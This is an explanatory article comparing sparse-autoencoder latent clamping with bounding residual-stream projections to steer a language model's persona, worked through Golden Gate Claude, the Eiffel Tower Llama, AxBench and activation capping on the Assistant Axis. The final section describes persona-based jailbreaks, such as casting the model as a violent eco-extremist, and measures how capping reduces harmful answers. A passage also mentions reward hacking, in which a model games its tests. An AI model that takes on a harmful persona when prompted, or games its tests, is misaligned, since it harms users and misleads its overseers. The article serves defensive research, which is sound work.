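# Clamping sparse-autoencoder latents versus bounding residual-stream directions to control a language model's persona

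## What do the two methods change inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that determine what it writes next. In activation steering, researchers overwrite some of these numbers while the model runs, which can change its behaviour without retraining it or adding to the prompt. One use is to hold a character trait steady, for example to keep a model from flattering its users or departing from its usual role as a helpful assistant.

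Latent clamping uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks an activation down into entries from a large learned dictionary. The researcher picks one entry and fixes its strength. Bounding needs no dictionary; the researcher picks a single direction in the space of activations and limits how far the activations may lie along it. Both methods add a vector to the model's activations, but they differ in where the vector comes from and what determines how much of it is added.

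### The residual stream, directions and projection

Both methods usually act on the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each token. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and each layer reads from it and adds a result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave this account, which most later work follows. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

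Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so an edit at a middle layer can affect every later layer. It can also affect later tokens, because attention copies information from one token's stream to another's. Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that the stream has no preferred set of axes, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read and write it, would not change the model's behaviour. There is therefore no particular reason for any single number in the stream to mean anything by itself.

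Directions are a better candidate. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents meaningful concepts as directions in its activation space, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper behind Golden Gate Claude, took it as a starting point. It is still a hypothesis, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it as somewhat contested. A direction here is a vector $v$ of length 1. The projection of an activation $h$ onto it is the inner product

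$$p = v \cdot h,$$

a single number for how far the activation lies along $v$.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, the direction $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ represented formality, and a token had the activation $h = (1,\ 3)$. The projection of $h$ onto $v$ is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3$. So $h$ is the sum of a part along $v$, $3v = (1.8,\ 2.4)$, and a remainder at right angles to $v$, $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$. An edit along $v$ changes the 3 but not the remainder.

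The edit can still change other concepts. If politeness, for example, had the direction $(0,\ 1)$, then raising the formality projection by 1 would raise the politeness projection by 0.8, because the two directions overlap. Such overlap is one way a well-aimed edit can have side effects, meaning any changes in behaviour other than the intended one.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE tries to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Many papers call the entries features; the name here is latents. The encoder gives each latent a number, its activation, for how strongly it is present in $h$:

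$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i).$$

Training sets the vector $w_i$ and the bias $b_i$, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A latent stays at exactly zero until $w_i \cdot h$ exceeds $-b_i$. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{h} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i.$$

Here $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant vector, and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, which the latent adds to the sum when it is active. The reconstruction error, $e = h - \hat{h}$, is the part of the activation missing from the sum.

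Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimise the average, over a great many activations, of

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\, \|d_i\|.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity among the latents, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the second relative to the first. The second term includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching every $d_i$, leaving the reconstruction the same. The design varies between SAEs. Those in Gemma Scope, a collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, replace the plain ReLU with a learned threshold for each latent and penalise the number of active latents instead of their summed strength.

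The two-dimensional example shows why penalizing active latents leads to some reconstruction error. The activation is again $(1,\ 3)$, and the dictionary has three entries, $(1,\ 0)$, $(0,\ 1)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, with no constant vector. The first two latents, active at 1 and 3, reconstruct the activation perfectly, with a loss of $4\lambda$. The third latent alone, active at 3, leaves a remainder of $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$, whose squared length is 1, so its loss is $1 + 3\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the single latent gives the lower loss, although its reconstruction is worse.

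In a real model, the SAE's reconstruction error can be considerable. Anthropic's three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error.

The toy dictionary had three entries for two dimensions, and real dictionaries are also far larger than the stream they describe. A space of 5,000 dimensions can hold only 5,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent more concepts than that. But the same space can hold vastly more directions that are *almost* at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these directions to represent concepts, with a little interference between them, which is why a dictionary meant to list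 every concept must have more entries than the stream has dimensions.

Two works challenged this motive in the autumn of 2026. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study a network's own neurons directly, without training a second network to untangle them. Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Both works are about neurons, the units inside the layers that write to the stream. If they are right, a learned dictionary seems less necessary, but clamping a latent would still change an activation in the same way.

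### Contrastive vectors and persona traits

To bound a projection one first needs a direction, and the common source is a contrastive vector: the mean activation on examples with a trait, minus the mean activation on examples without it. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows a typical procedure. For each trait its authors wrote one system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) to encourage the trait and another to bring out its opposite. They put the same 20 questions to the model under both. They kept an answer only if a second language model, acting as judge, gave it at least 50 points out of 100 for the trait and for coherence, and then they took the difference of the means. Writing $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the two means, and dividing by the length to get a unit vector,

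$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|}.$$

The subtraction should roughly cancel whatever the two sets of answers share, such as the subject of the questions, but it keeps any consistent difference between them, which may include more than the trait. One of the formality pairs in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a professional email on quarterly performance with a text message to a friend about how the quarter went, so the two differ in medium and reader as well as formality. A vector built only from pairs like this could partly represent email as well as formality, which is a good reason to test it on other topics and genres, as that paper does.

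Contrastive vectors differ from SAEs mainly in needing labels, since somebody has to name a trait and sort examples before computing the vector. An SAE is trained without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each latent responds to. Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a set of linear probes (simple detectors) whose labels nobody yet knows. For Templeton and colleagues this was the chief attraction, because the SAE's dictionary of latents may contain useful abstractions that no one would have thought to specify. It may also lack one that somebody wants. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

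Here, a persona trait is a tendency that a judge can score across many answers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) combined ten system prompts with 20 questions that had not been used to make the vector, which gave 200 answers per trait. A language model judged each answer, scoring it from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherency, and the paper checked these scores against human ones. This definition deliberately leaves open what sycophancy is inside the network. One flattering answer is not enough to establish a trait. A rise in the mean score from 10 to 60 under steering counts as a change in the trait.

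The procedure fails for some traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) classes a trait as intractable if the model's unsteered score is below 70 and steering raises it by 10 points or less on average. A trait is also intractable if the contrast yields no usable signal, for instance because the model refuses to write the positive examples.

### Four rules for editing along a direction

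There are four simple rules for changing the activation of a token whose projection onto a direction $v$ is $p$. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them: addition, cap and floor. The fourth, the fixed clamp or projection clamping, moves every token to the same projection $c$. Its best-known case, $c = 0$, removes the direction from the activation; *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) writes this case as $h - v(v \cdot h)$. The last two columns of the table show the results for tokens with projections of 3 and 1 when the added amount $s$, the fixed value $c$ and the threshold $\tau$ all equal 2.

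| Rule | New activation | New projection | Token at 3 | Token at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | $h + s\,v$ | $p + s$ | 5 | 3 |
| Fixed clamp | $h + (c - p)\,v$ | $c$ | 2 | 2 |
| Floor | $h + \max(0,\ \tau - p)\,v$ | $\max(p, \tau)$ | 3 | 2 |
| Cap | $h - \max(0,\ p - \tau)\,v$ | $\min(p, \tau)$ | 2 | 1 |

For the earlier activation $(1,\ 3)$, addition gives $(2.2,\ 4.6)$, the fixed clamp and the cap both give $(0.4,\ 2.2)$, and the floor changes nothing. The formulas require $v$ to have length 1. With a longer vector, the edit would be too large and the clamp would not give the value $c$.

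Addition takes no account of where a token already is, so it pushes a token that is high on the trait higher still. The fixed clamp does take account of it, but it also wipes out all variation: a trait that would normally rise and fall with the conversation now sits at one value on every token. A floor or a cap leaves alone any token on the permitted side of the threshold, and the choice of threshold decides how many tokens it touches. Meek and colleagues chose caps over uniform addition largely for this reason. (A floor and a cap at the same threshold, applied together, amount to a fixed clamp.)

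Latent clamping resembles the fixed clamp, but it fixes the latent's activation $f_i(h)$, which the encoder computes from $w_i$ and a bias, rather than the projection onto the decoder direction $d_i$. The two values can differ. A latent may be zero on a token whose activation $h$ already has a large component along $d_i$, and clamping the latent to a high value then adds the full amount to that component.

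The best-known example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024 after turning up the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. If asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's post *Golden Gate Claude*.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced activation capping in *The Assistant Axis*. They made a contrastive vector pointing from a model's role-playing states to its default assistant state. Despite the name "capping", they then kept the projection of the model's activations onto this vector from dropping below a threshold.

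The two published methods differ in both the source of the direction and the rule for moving along it. A researcher could also put a floor under the projection onto an SAE's decoder direction, or clamp a contrastive vector to a fixed value, so a difference in results between the methods may not be due to the SAE's dictionary. With that caution, we can ask which method more reliably moves the judge's score for a trait by the intended amount across many kinds of conversation, and which disturbs more of the model's other behaviour.

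## How is a latent clamped, and what did Golden Gate Claude show?

Templeton and colleagues clamped latents in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and Jørgensen and Hansen used the same procedure on Gemma 2 in 2026. The SAE takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, and clamping edits the stream at that same layer. In Claude 3 Sonnet, this layer was halfway through the model.

### The procedure, step by step

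For each token, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the model as usual up to the chosen layer and take the activation $h$.
2. Run the SAE on $h$ to get the latents' activations $f_j(h)$ and the reconstruction $\hat{h}$, and set aside the reconstruction error $e$.
3. Overwrite the activation of the chosen latent $i$ with a fixed value $c$, and leave every other latent at the value the encoder gave it.
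4. Decode again, which gives $\hat{h}' = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + c\,d_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j(h)\, d_j$.
5. Add the old error back, so that $h' = \hat{h}' + e$, and run the remaining layers on $h'$ instead of $h$.

Suppose the earlier activation $(1,\ 3)$ has a single active latent, with decoder direction $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and activation 3. The reconstruction is $(1.8,\ 2.4)$ and the error is $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$. Clamping the latent to 5 changes the reconstruction to $(3,\ 4)$, and adding the error gives $(2.2,\ 4.6)$. The net change is $(c - f_i(h))\,d_i$, here twice the decoder direction, because the error and the rest of the reconstruction stay the same.

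Now suppose a different latent has the decoder direction $(0,\ 1)$ and the encoder left it at zero. Clamping it to 5 gives $(1,\ 8)$, because the clamp adds the full 5 to the existing component of 3. Projection clamping to 5 along the same direction would have given $(1,\ 5)$.

Templeton and colleagues made this edit on every input and at every token position, in the user's question as well as the model's answer. The later layers therefore process the question as if it already contained the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp even at the special token that marks the beginning of the text.

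The clamped value needs a unit because a raw activation of 5 may be large for one latent and small for another. Templeton and colleagues express it as a multiple (such as 10×) of the highest activation the latent reached on the SAE's training data. They also use negative values, which push the activation away from the concept.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The latent behind Golden Gate Claude is labeled 34M/31164353 because it is entry 31,164,353 in a dictionary of about 34 million. Almost all of its strongest activations on sample text were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weaker ones included activations on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. It had the highest average activation of any latent on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. It also activated on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data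 contained only text.

All of this evidence is correlational, and Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent could respond reliably to something and still have no function in the model. Finding out what a latent does therefore requires changing it. Activity was a poor guide to importance on two prompts that they examined closely, where the correlation between how active a latent was and how much removing it changed the output was only 0.12.

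Clamping the bridge latent to 10 times its maximum made the model identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping a latent for transport infrastructure to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. A large positive value on a latent for errors in code made the model invent an error message for code that had no bug, and a large negative value made it predict the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug.

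In the public demonstration of May 2024, the model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in its replies to most queries, even when it was irrelevant. Asked for a love story, the model would write about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Asked what it imagined it looked like, it would usually describe the bridge. Anthropic stressed that it had not used a system prompt or further training to tell the model to play a part, and called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The announcement did not give the value at which Anthropic clamped the latent.

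### A causal effect, but a poor model of trait control

The demonstration is good evidence that the latent's decoder direction has a causal effect. The researchers inferred the latent's meaning from text on which it was active, then switched it on in conversations where it would have been inactive, and the output changed as they would expect from that meaning. The code-error latent may be even better evidence, because reversing the sign of the clamp reversed the effect. These results don't show what the Golden Gate latent contributes at its ordinary strength. The later layers never receive a value ten times the maximum in normal use, and their response to it may not be a magnified version of their usual response.

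Golden Gate Claude is a much less useful model for controlling a persona trait. A latent for a landmark is normally inactive on nearly all text. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) recreated the demonstration with an Eiffel Tower latent that is active on only 0.007% of tokens. When such a latent is active, it signals to later layers that the landmark is relevant. Clamping replaces this information with a constant, so the model brings up the bridge even in a love story. That was the purpose of the demonstration, but someone who wants a less sycophantic model presumably wants the same lentil soup recipe as before, and a change only where the model would otherwise have flattered the user.

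The Golden Gate Bridge clamp also had no target level to meet. A stronger clamp worked better until the text became incoherent, and a single answer was enough to show that it had worked. A persona trait has to reach a particular level, often well inside the model's normal range, and stay there over many conversations. Templeton and colleagues report that clamping could alter the model's demeanour, preferences and stated goals, but they support this with example transcripts, which cannot show how reliable the change was.

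Clamping the latent made the model claim to *be* the bridge, as well as talk about it too often. The latent stood for a place, so this change in persona was less expected than the change in topic. An edit that changes only one latent activation out of 34 million can therefore have broad effects on behaviour. Anthropic warned users of the demonstration that the model might act in unexpected and even jarring ways.

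A demonstration by Goodfire comes closer to a trait because it concerns a manner of speaking. Goodfire's researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, about the Andromeda Galaxy while setting a latent for talking like a pirate to a series of values. Claude then scored each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it was both coherent and piratical. This combined score is convenient for finding a good value for the latent, but a low score could mean either that the answer didn't sound like a pirate or that it was incoherent.

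### How far a latent can go

Templeton and colleagues usually tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and the value they needed varied from latent to latent. At around ±100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely. Clamping a latent at its observed maximum, the level it reaches in a passage plainly about the bridge, was typically not enough to make the model talk about the bridge, and the reason is not obvious.

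They guess that a latent is normally active alongside related ones. In a real passage about the bridge, latents for San Francisco, suspension bridges and sightseeing might all be active, and a clamp that raises only one of them has to compensate for the rest. The way large dictionaries divide up concepts fits this guess. San Francisco had one latent in the dictionary of 1 million entries, two in the one of 4 million and eleven in the one of 34 million, so each latent in the largest dictionary may carry only part of what the model represents about the city.

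Louapre's project is a partial test. Louapre, who works at Hugging Face, wanted to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as obsessed with the Eiffel Tower as Claude had been with the Golden Gate Bridge. Layer 15, near the middle of the model's 32 layers, had one clear latent for the tower, but steering it alone gave mediocre results. Louapre then steered two, and later eight, Eiffel Tower latents together, tuning their strengths. The results improved only marginally, and the model mentioned the tower slightly less often. If one latent needs extreme values only because its companions are missing, adding them should have helped more. But the eight latents came from four different layers, and Louapre suspects that they largely duplicated one another, which is not the situation Templeton and colleagues had in mind.

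The range of strengths that worked for Llama was also much narrower than Claude's. Louapre first added multiples of the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, to every token's activation. Below a strength of 5, the model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, but its fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. Above 10, it produced strings such as "E E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, or about 1.8 times the latent's maximum of 4.77. Strengths above 20, roughly 4 times the maximum, almost always gave gibberish, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet could still hold a conversation at 10 times the maximum.

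Louapre could not explain this difference, but part of it may come from measuring strength in multiples of a latent's maximum. The maximum does not show how long the added vector is relative to the activation it is added to. If the vector is relatively short at the maximum, ten times the maximum could still be a moderate push. At layer 15 of Llama, the activations had a typical length of about 15, and the model's behaviour changed markedly once the added vector was about half that length. Outsiders cannot easily calculate the same ratio for the bridge latent, because Templeton and colleagues did not report the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and their scaling of the activations depends on the width of its residual stream.

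The best strength also depended on the prompt. When Louapre asked the model who it was, a strength of 8 made it pretend to be a large metal structure, and 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When Louapre asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 produced a clear reference to the tower. A fixed strength may therefore be too weak to maintain a trait in one conversation but strong enough to make the output incoherent in another. Both tests used addition, though, and a rule that accounts for the latent's current activation might do better.

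### Addition, fixed clamp and minimum clamp

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods (Wu et al., 2025), compared three rules: adding the decoder direction, the fixed clamp described above, and a minimum clamp. The minimum clamp raises the latent to $c$ when it is below $c$ and otherwise leaves it alone, just as a floor does with a projection. The table gives the multiple of $d_i$ that each rule adds when the added amount $s$ and the target $c$ are both 8.

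| Rule | Multiple of $d_i$ added | Latent at 0 | Latent at 4 | Latent at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | $s$ | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Fixed clamp | $c - f_i(h)$ | 8 | 4 | −2 |
| Minimum clamp | $\max(0,\ c - f_i(h))$ | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The three rules have the same effect whenever the latent is at zero. A latent as rarely active as the Eiffel Tower's is at zero on nearly every token of an ordinary conversation, so the rules differ only once the text turns to the tower. The two clamps differ from each other only where the latent exceeds the target on its own, which should almost never happen if the target is several times the highest recorded activation.

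In AxBench a language model judges each answer on three criteria: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. It awards 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The overall score for the answer is the harmonic mean of the three,

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ here stand for the three ratings. The score is zero if any of them is zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept earns nothing, and neither does gibberish about the concept.

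Wu and colleagues tested SAEs on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Their main results used addition, and a comparison in the appendix found that clamping did worse on average, with a smaller gap in the 9B model. Replacing the fixed clamp with the minimum clamp made no significant difference, roughly as the arithmetic above predicts for high targets. A minimum clamp could still be useful when the target is within the latent's natural range, because it would leave some tokens unchanged.

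Louapre came to the opposite conclusion about clamping. The test used 400 instructions, answers of up to 512 tokens and a judge modelled on AxBench's. With addition at the best strength, 8.5, the answers averaged 1.03 for including the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The overall score was only 0.44, whereas the harmonic mean of those three averages is about 1.0, so the points for the three criteria must often have gone to different answers. Some mentioned the tower but were incoherent, and others read well but left it out. Clamping at the same value made the model mention the tower more often without harming fluency or instruction following. Making word choice less random and penalising repetition then improved fluency. Even so, a plain instruction to mention the tower worked much better than steering.

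### Why the two results might conflict

Louapre names the differences in models and dictionaries as a possible reason for the reversal. Model size alone cannot explain it, because Louapre's Llama has 8 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the Gemma model in which clamping was still behind addition. The gap in AxBench did shrink as the model grew, so clamping might overtake addition in a larger model.

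The number of latents probably matters more. AxBench averaged over many concepts, whereas Louapre studied only the Eiffel Tower and chose its latent by hand. With 400 answers per condition, Louapre could treat a difference of 0.14 standard deviations as statistically significant. That many answers make it less likely that the choice of prompts explains the result, but the latent itself could still be unusual, so clamping could be worse than addition on average and still be better for the Eiffel Tower.

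Jørgensen and Hansen's work on Gemma 2 9B suggests that the choice of latent matters a great deal. They used Templeton and colleagues' clamp throughout. When they clamped 100 random latents and relied on the labels in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, their scores were largely in line with AxBench's poor ones. They then matched latents to topics by checking which ones were active on Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged with the topic, and tuned the strength for each latent separately, trying 20 values from 100 to 575 in raw units. For several of the forums, the clamped latents scored about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. They did not run addition on the same latents, so their results don't show whether clamping or addition is better, but they do show that clamping can score well on this benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering with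 latents as "controlled" damage to the model and consider it of little use in production.

The judge's scoring may also explain some of the disagreement. Louapre found the judge harsh and literal, since it sometimes gave no credit for mentioning Paris or a large metal structure. Jørgensen and Hansen collected cases in which AxBench's judge gave a concept score of zero to text that was on the right topic or a closely related one. An average of such ratings could favour whichever rule makes the model name the concept outright.

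Louapre also offers two explanations of why clamping should help. The first is that addition overshoots. Once the model has written "Eiffel Tower", the latent becomes active by itself. Adding 8.5 to an activation of 4.77 then takes it to about 13, well into the range where Llama produced gibberish, whereas a clamp would hold it at 8.5. This is plausible, but it predicts better fluency, and Louapre found unchanged fluency and more mentions of the tower. The second is that parts of the model suppress a concept that has become unnaturally strong, and that clamping overrides this suppression. An example of the suppression is when a steered model writes that it is the Eiffel Tower and then takes it back.

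The second explanation has a problem if "clamping" means latent clamping. The encoder never gives a latent a value below zero, so a clamp at 8.5 adds at most 8.5 times the decoder direction. Addition adds that full amount on every token, so latent clamping can never push harder than addition. It also can't detect when something has pushed the activation away from the tower. Projection clamping can push harder than addition because a projection can be negative. If a token's projection onto the decoder direction is −3, projection clamping at 8.5 adds 11.5.

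In the code for the Eiffel Tower Llama's chat demo, the clamping option removes the activation's existing projection onto the decoder direction and then adds the chosen amount, without using the encoder. If Louapre's evaluation did the same, then AxBench and the Eiffel Tower project tested two different operations, both called clamping, and their results need not conflict. Projection clamping pushes harder than addition on tokens with negative projections, which would also explain the extra mentions of the tower, but it should then reduce fluency somewhat, and Louapre saw no loss. Louapre tried clamping only at the strength that had been best for addition, so its effects at other strengths are unknown. If the evaluation did use projection clamping, the best-documented attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude is evidence for that method, and the SAE contributed only the direction.

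## How is a projection bounded, and what did activation capping achieve?

In activation capping, Lu and colleagues keep the projection onto a contrastive vector, the Assistant Axis, from falling below a set minimum. The projection measures how far the model is acting as its default assistant, the character its developers trained it to play, rather than as another character. This is broader than a trait such as sycophancy.

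### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up a list of 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as one about people who take credit for others' work. Combining every prompt with every question gave 1,200 answers per role. They collected another 1,200 answers from the default assistant, using either one of four neutral prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", or no system prompt.

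A second language model judged whether each answer was fully in character, partly in character (the model still called itself an AI) or not in character. For each role with at least ten usable answers, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the answers' tokens to get a role vector. The Assistant Axis at a given layer is then

$$v = \frac{\bar a - \bar r}{\|\bar a - \bar r\|},$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean activation on the default assistant's answers and $\bar r$ is the mean of the role vectors from fully in-character answers.

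The idea came from a principal component analysis of the role vectors, which finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the first component ran from characters like the bard, the ghost and the leviathan to roles like the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant. The default assistant was only 3% of the way in from the edge of the range that the roles covered on this component, compared with at least 27% on each of the next nine. The main difference between characters, as these models represent them, therefore seems to be how much they resemble the assistant.

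The axis and the first component point in similar but not identical directions. Their cosine similarity was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer. That is high for a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly at right angles, but 0.71 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Lu and colleagues recommend the contrastive vector because the first component may not mean the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of their three models, the first component did not clearly separate the assistant from other characters.

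Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt Qwen's axis from a random 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as between two of their own runs. So the direction hardly depends on which roles are drawn from the list. It depends more on how the contrast is built, since the similarity fell to 0.831 when Yoo and colleagues contrasted the assistant with just five roles from the far end of the axis. It may also depend on the list itself, which a language model helped to write. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the SAE latents behind the assistant and its personas, uses a similar contrast only as a measuring scale, without claiming that it is the unique assistant direction, which seems appropriately cautious.

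Before bounding the projection, Lu and colleagues used addition to check that the direction affects behaviour. When they pushed every token away from the assistant end at a middle layer, the models became more likely to take on a role fully. For example, when a system prompt told Qwen to act as a debugger, it gave its name as Qwen without steering, but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often led to mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt cast them as a villain. Opposite pushes had opposite effects, as with the code-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, but here they changed the character the model played.

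### The update rule, term by term

Activation capping replaces each activation $h$ at a chosen layer as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

The term $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection $p$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. For a token above the threshold, $p - \tau$ is positive, so the minimum is zero and the rule leaves the activation unchanged. When a token is below the threshold, the minimum is the negative number $p - \tau$, and subtracting $(p - \tau)\,v$ adds the missing amount, $(\tau - p)\,v$.

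Suppose the axis is the earlier direction $v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and the threshold is 2. The token at $(1,\ 3)$ has a projection of 3, which is above the threshold, so the rule leaves it unchanged. A token at $(2,\ -1)$ has a projection of $0.6 \times 2 - 0.8 \times 1 = 0.4$, which is 1.6 below the threshold. The rule therefore adds $1.6\,v = (0.96,\ 1.28)$, which moves the token to $(2.96,\ 0.28)$ and raises its projection to 2.

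This is the floor from the earlier table in different notation. Replacing the minimum with a maximum would give an upper bound, as Lu and colleagues mention in a footnote. Meek and colleagues later used an upper bound against reward hacking, in which a model games its tests. The name "capping" makes more sense given that a floor under the projection onto $v$ is also a cap on the projection onto $-v$, which limits how far the model can move towards role-playing.

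Like the other rules for editing along a direction, this one needs a $v$ of length 1. If the length is $L$ instead, adding $(\tau - p)\,v$ changes the inner product with $v$ by $(\tau - p)L^2$, and the new value is

$$p + (\tau - p)L^2,$$

which equals $\tau$ only when $L = 1$. The error would be enormous in practice. Before normalisation, the English axis that Yoo and colleagues computed for Qwen had a length of 23.17, whose square is about 537. A token one unit short of the threshold would end up some 536 units above it.

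### Choosing the threshold and the layers

The Golden Gate clamp set a latent to ten times its highest recorded activation. Lu and colleagues instead looked for a threshold within the range of projections their models already produced. They projected 912,000 samples onto the axis, including answers from the default assistant and answers in which the model took on other identities. They tried thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful answers and preserving abilities. It was also close to the mean projection of the assistant's own answers, which they took as a sign that the choice was reasonable.

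The floor applies to each token separately, and individual tokens vary more than their average, so it must raise many tokens in ordinary answers. If the assistant's tokens are spread evenly around their mean, a floor at the mean raises half of them. The share is probably less than half in English, because Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's mean default activation in English lies above the published threshold (the means for 30 other languages lie below it). Their conclusion that the floor leaves the English default state unchanged holds only for the mean.

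Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a post about the paper, describes capping as a "light-touch" intervention that acts only when activations leave their normal range. That description fits the size of most edits, since a token's activation moves only slightly if it is slightly below the threshold. It fits the number of tokens affected less well.

The percentile is puzzling. Counted from the bottom, a floor at the 25th percentile would raise a quarter of the calibration samples. But the assistant is at the high end of the axis, and the sample contains far more answers written under role and trait prompts than default assistant answers, so the assistant's mean is probably well above the 25th percentile. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues also call the 1st percentile stricter than the 25th, although a floor at the 1st percentile would affect almost nothing. Both remarks make sense if they counted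 percentiles from the assistant end, as they would if their code stored the axis pointing the other way and applied an upper bound. The floor would then raise about three quarters of the calibration samples. This is an inference from two remarks, so anyone reusing the published threshold should check the sign first.

The floor also had to act at several adjacent layers at once to have a useful effect. Lu and colleagues computed a separate axis for each layer and tried ranges of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, centred at different depths. The best ranges were layers 46–53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56–71 of Llama's 80. They report no capping results for Gemma.

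They do not explain why one layer is too few. A likely reason is that later layers also write to the stream and can push the projection back down after a single correction. Repeating a floor is fairly safe because each layer adds only what is missing, whereas addition at eight layers would add the full amount eight times. If two layers share the same axis and nothing lowers the projection between them, the second floor has no effect.

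### Jailbreaks and benchmarks

Lu and colleagues tested the method with persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that try to get harmful answers by telling the model to play someone who would give them. One prompt casts the model as an eco-extremist who promotes violence, and is followed by a question about how to disrupt businesses. They sampled 1,100 combinations of prompt and question from an existing dataset covering 44 categories of harm. A language model judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples.

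In the paper's earlier steering tests, these jailbreaks made the unedited models give harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the jailbreak. With the best settings, activation capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% (Anthropic gives the figure as roughly 50%). This is a relative reduction, so starting rates in that range would leave about 26% to 35% of answers harmful, still far more than without the jailbreak.

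Four benchmarks measured the cost to the models' abilities:

| Benchmark | Ability tested | Problems used |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | Mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

Lu and colleagues included EQ-Bench because they suspected the floor might weaken softer skills. Performance did not drop at the chosen settings, and some settings slightly raised a few scores. They ran these benchmarks to measure the effect of capping, so the results do not show how much ability the model would have lost if addition had been used to achieve the same reduction in harm.

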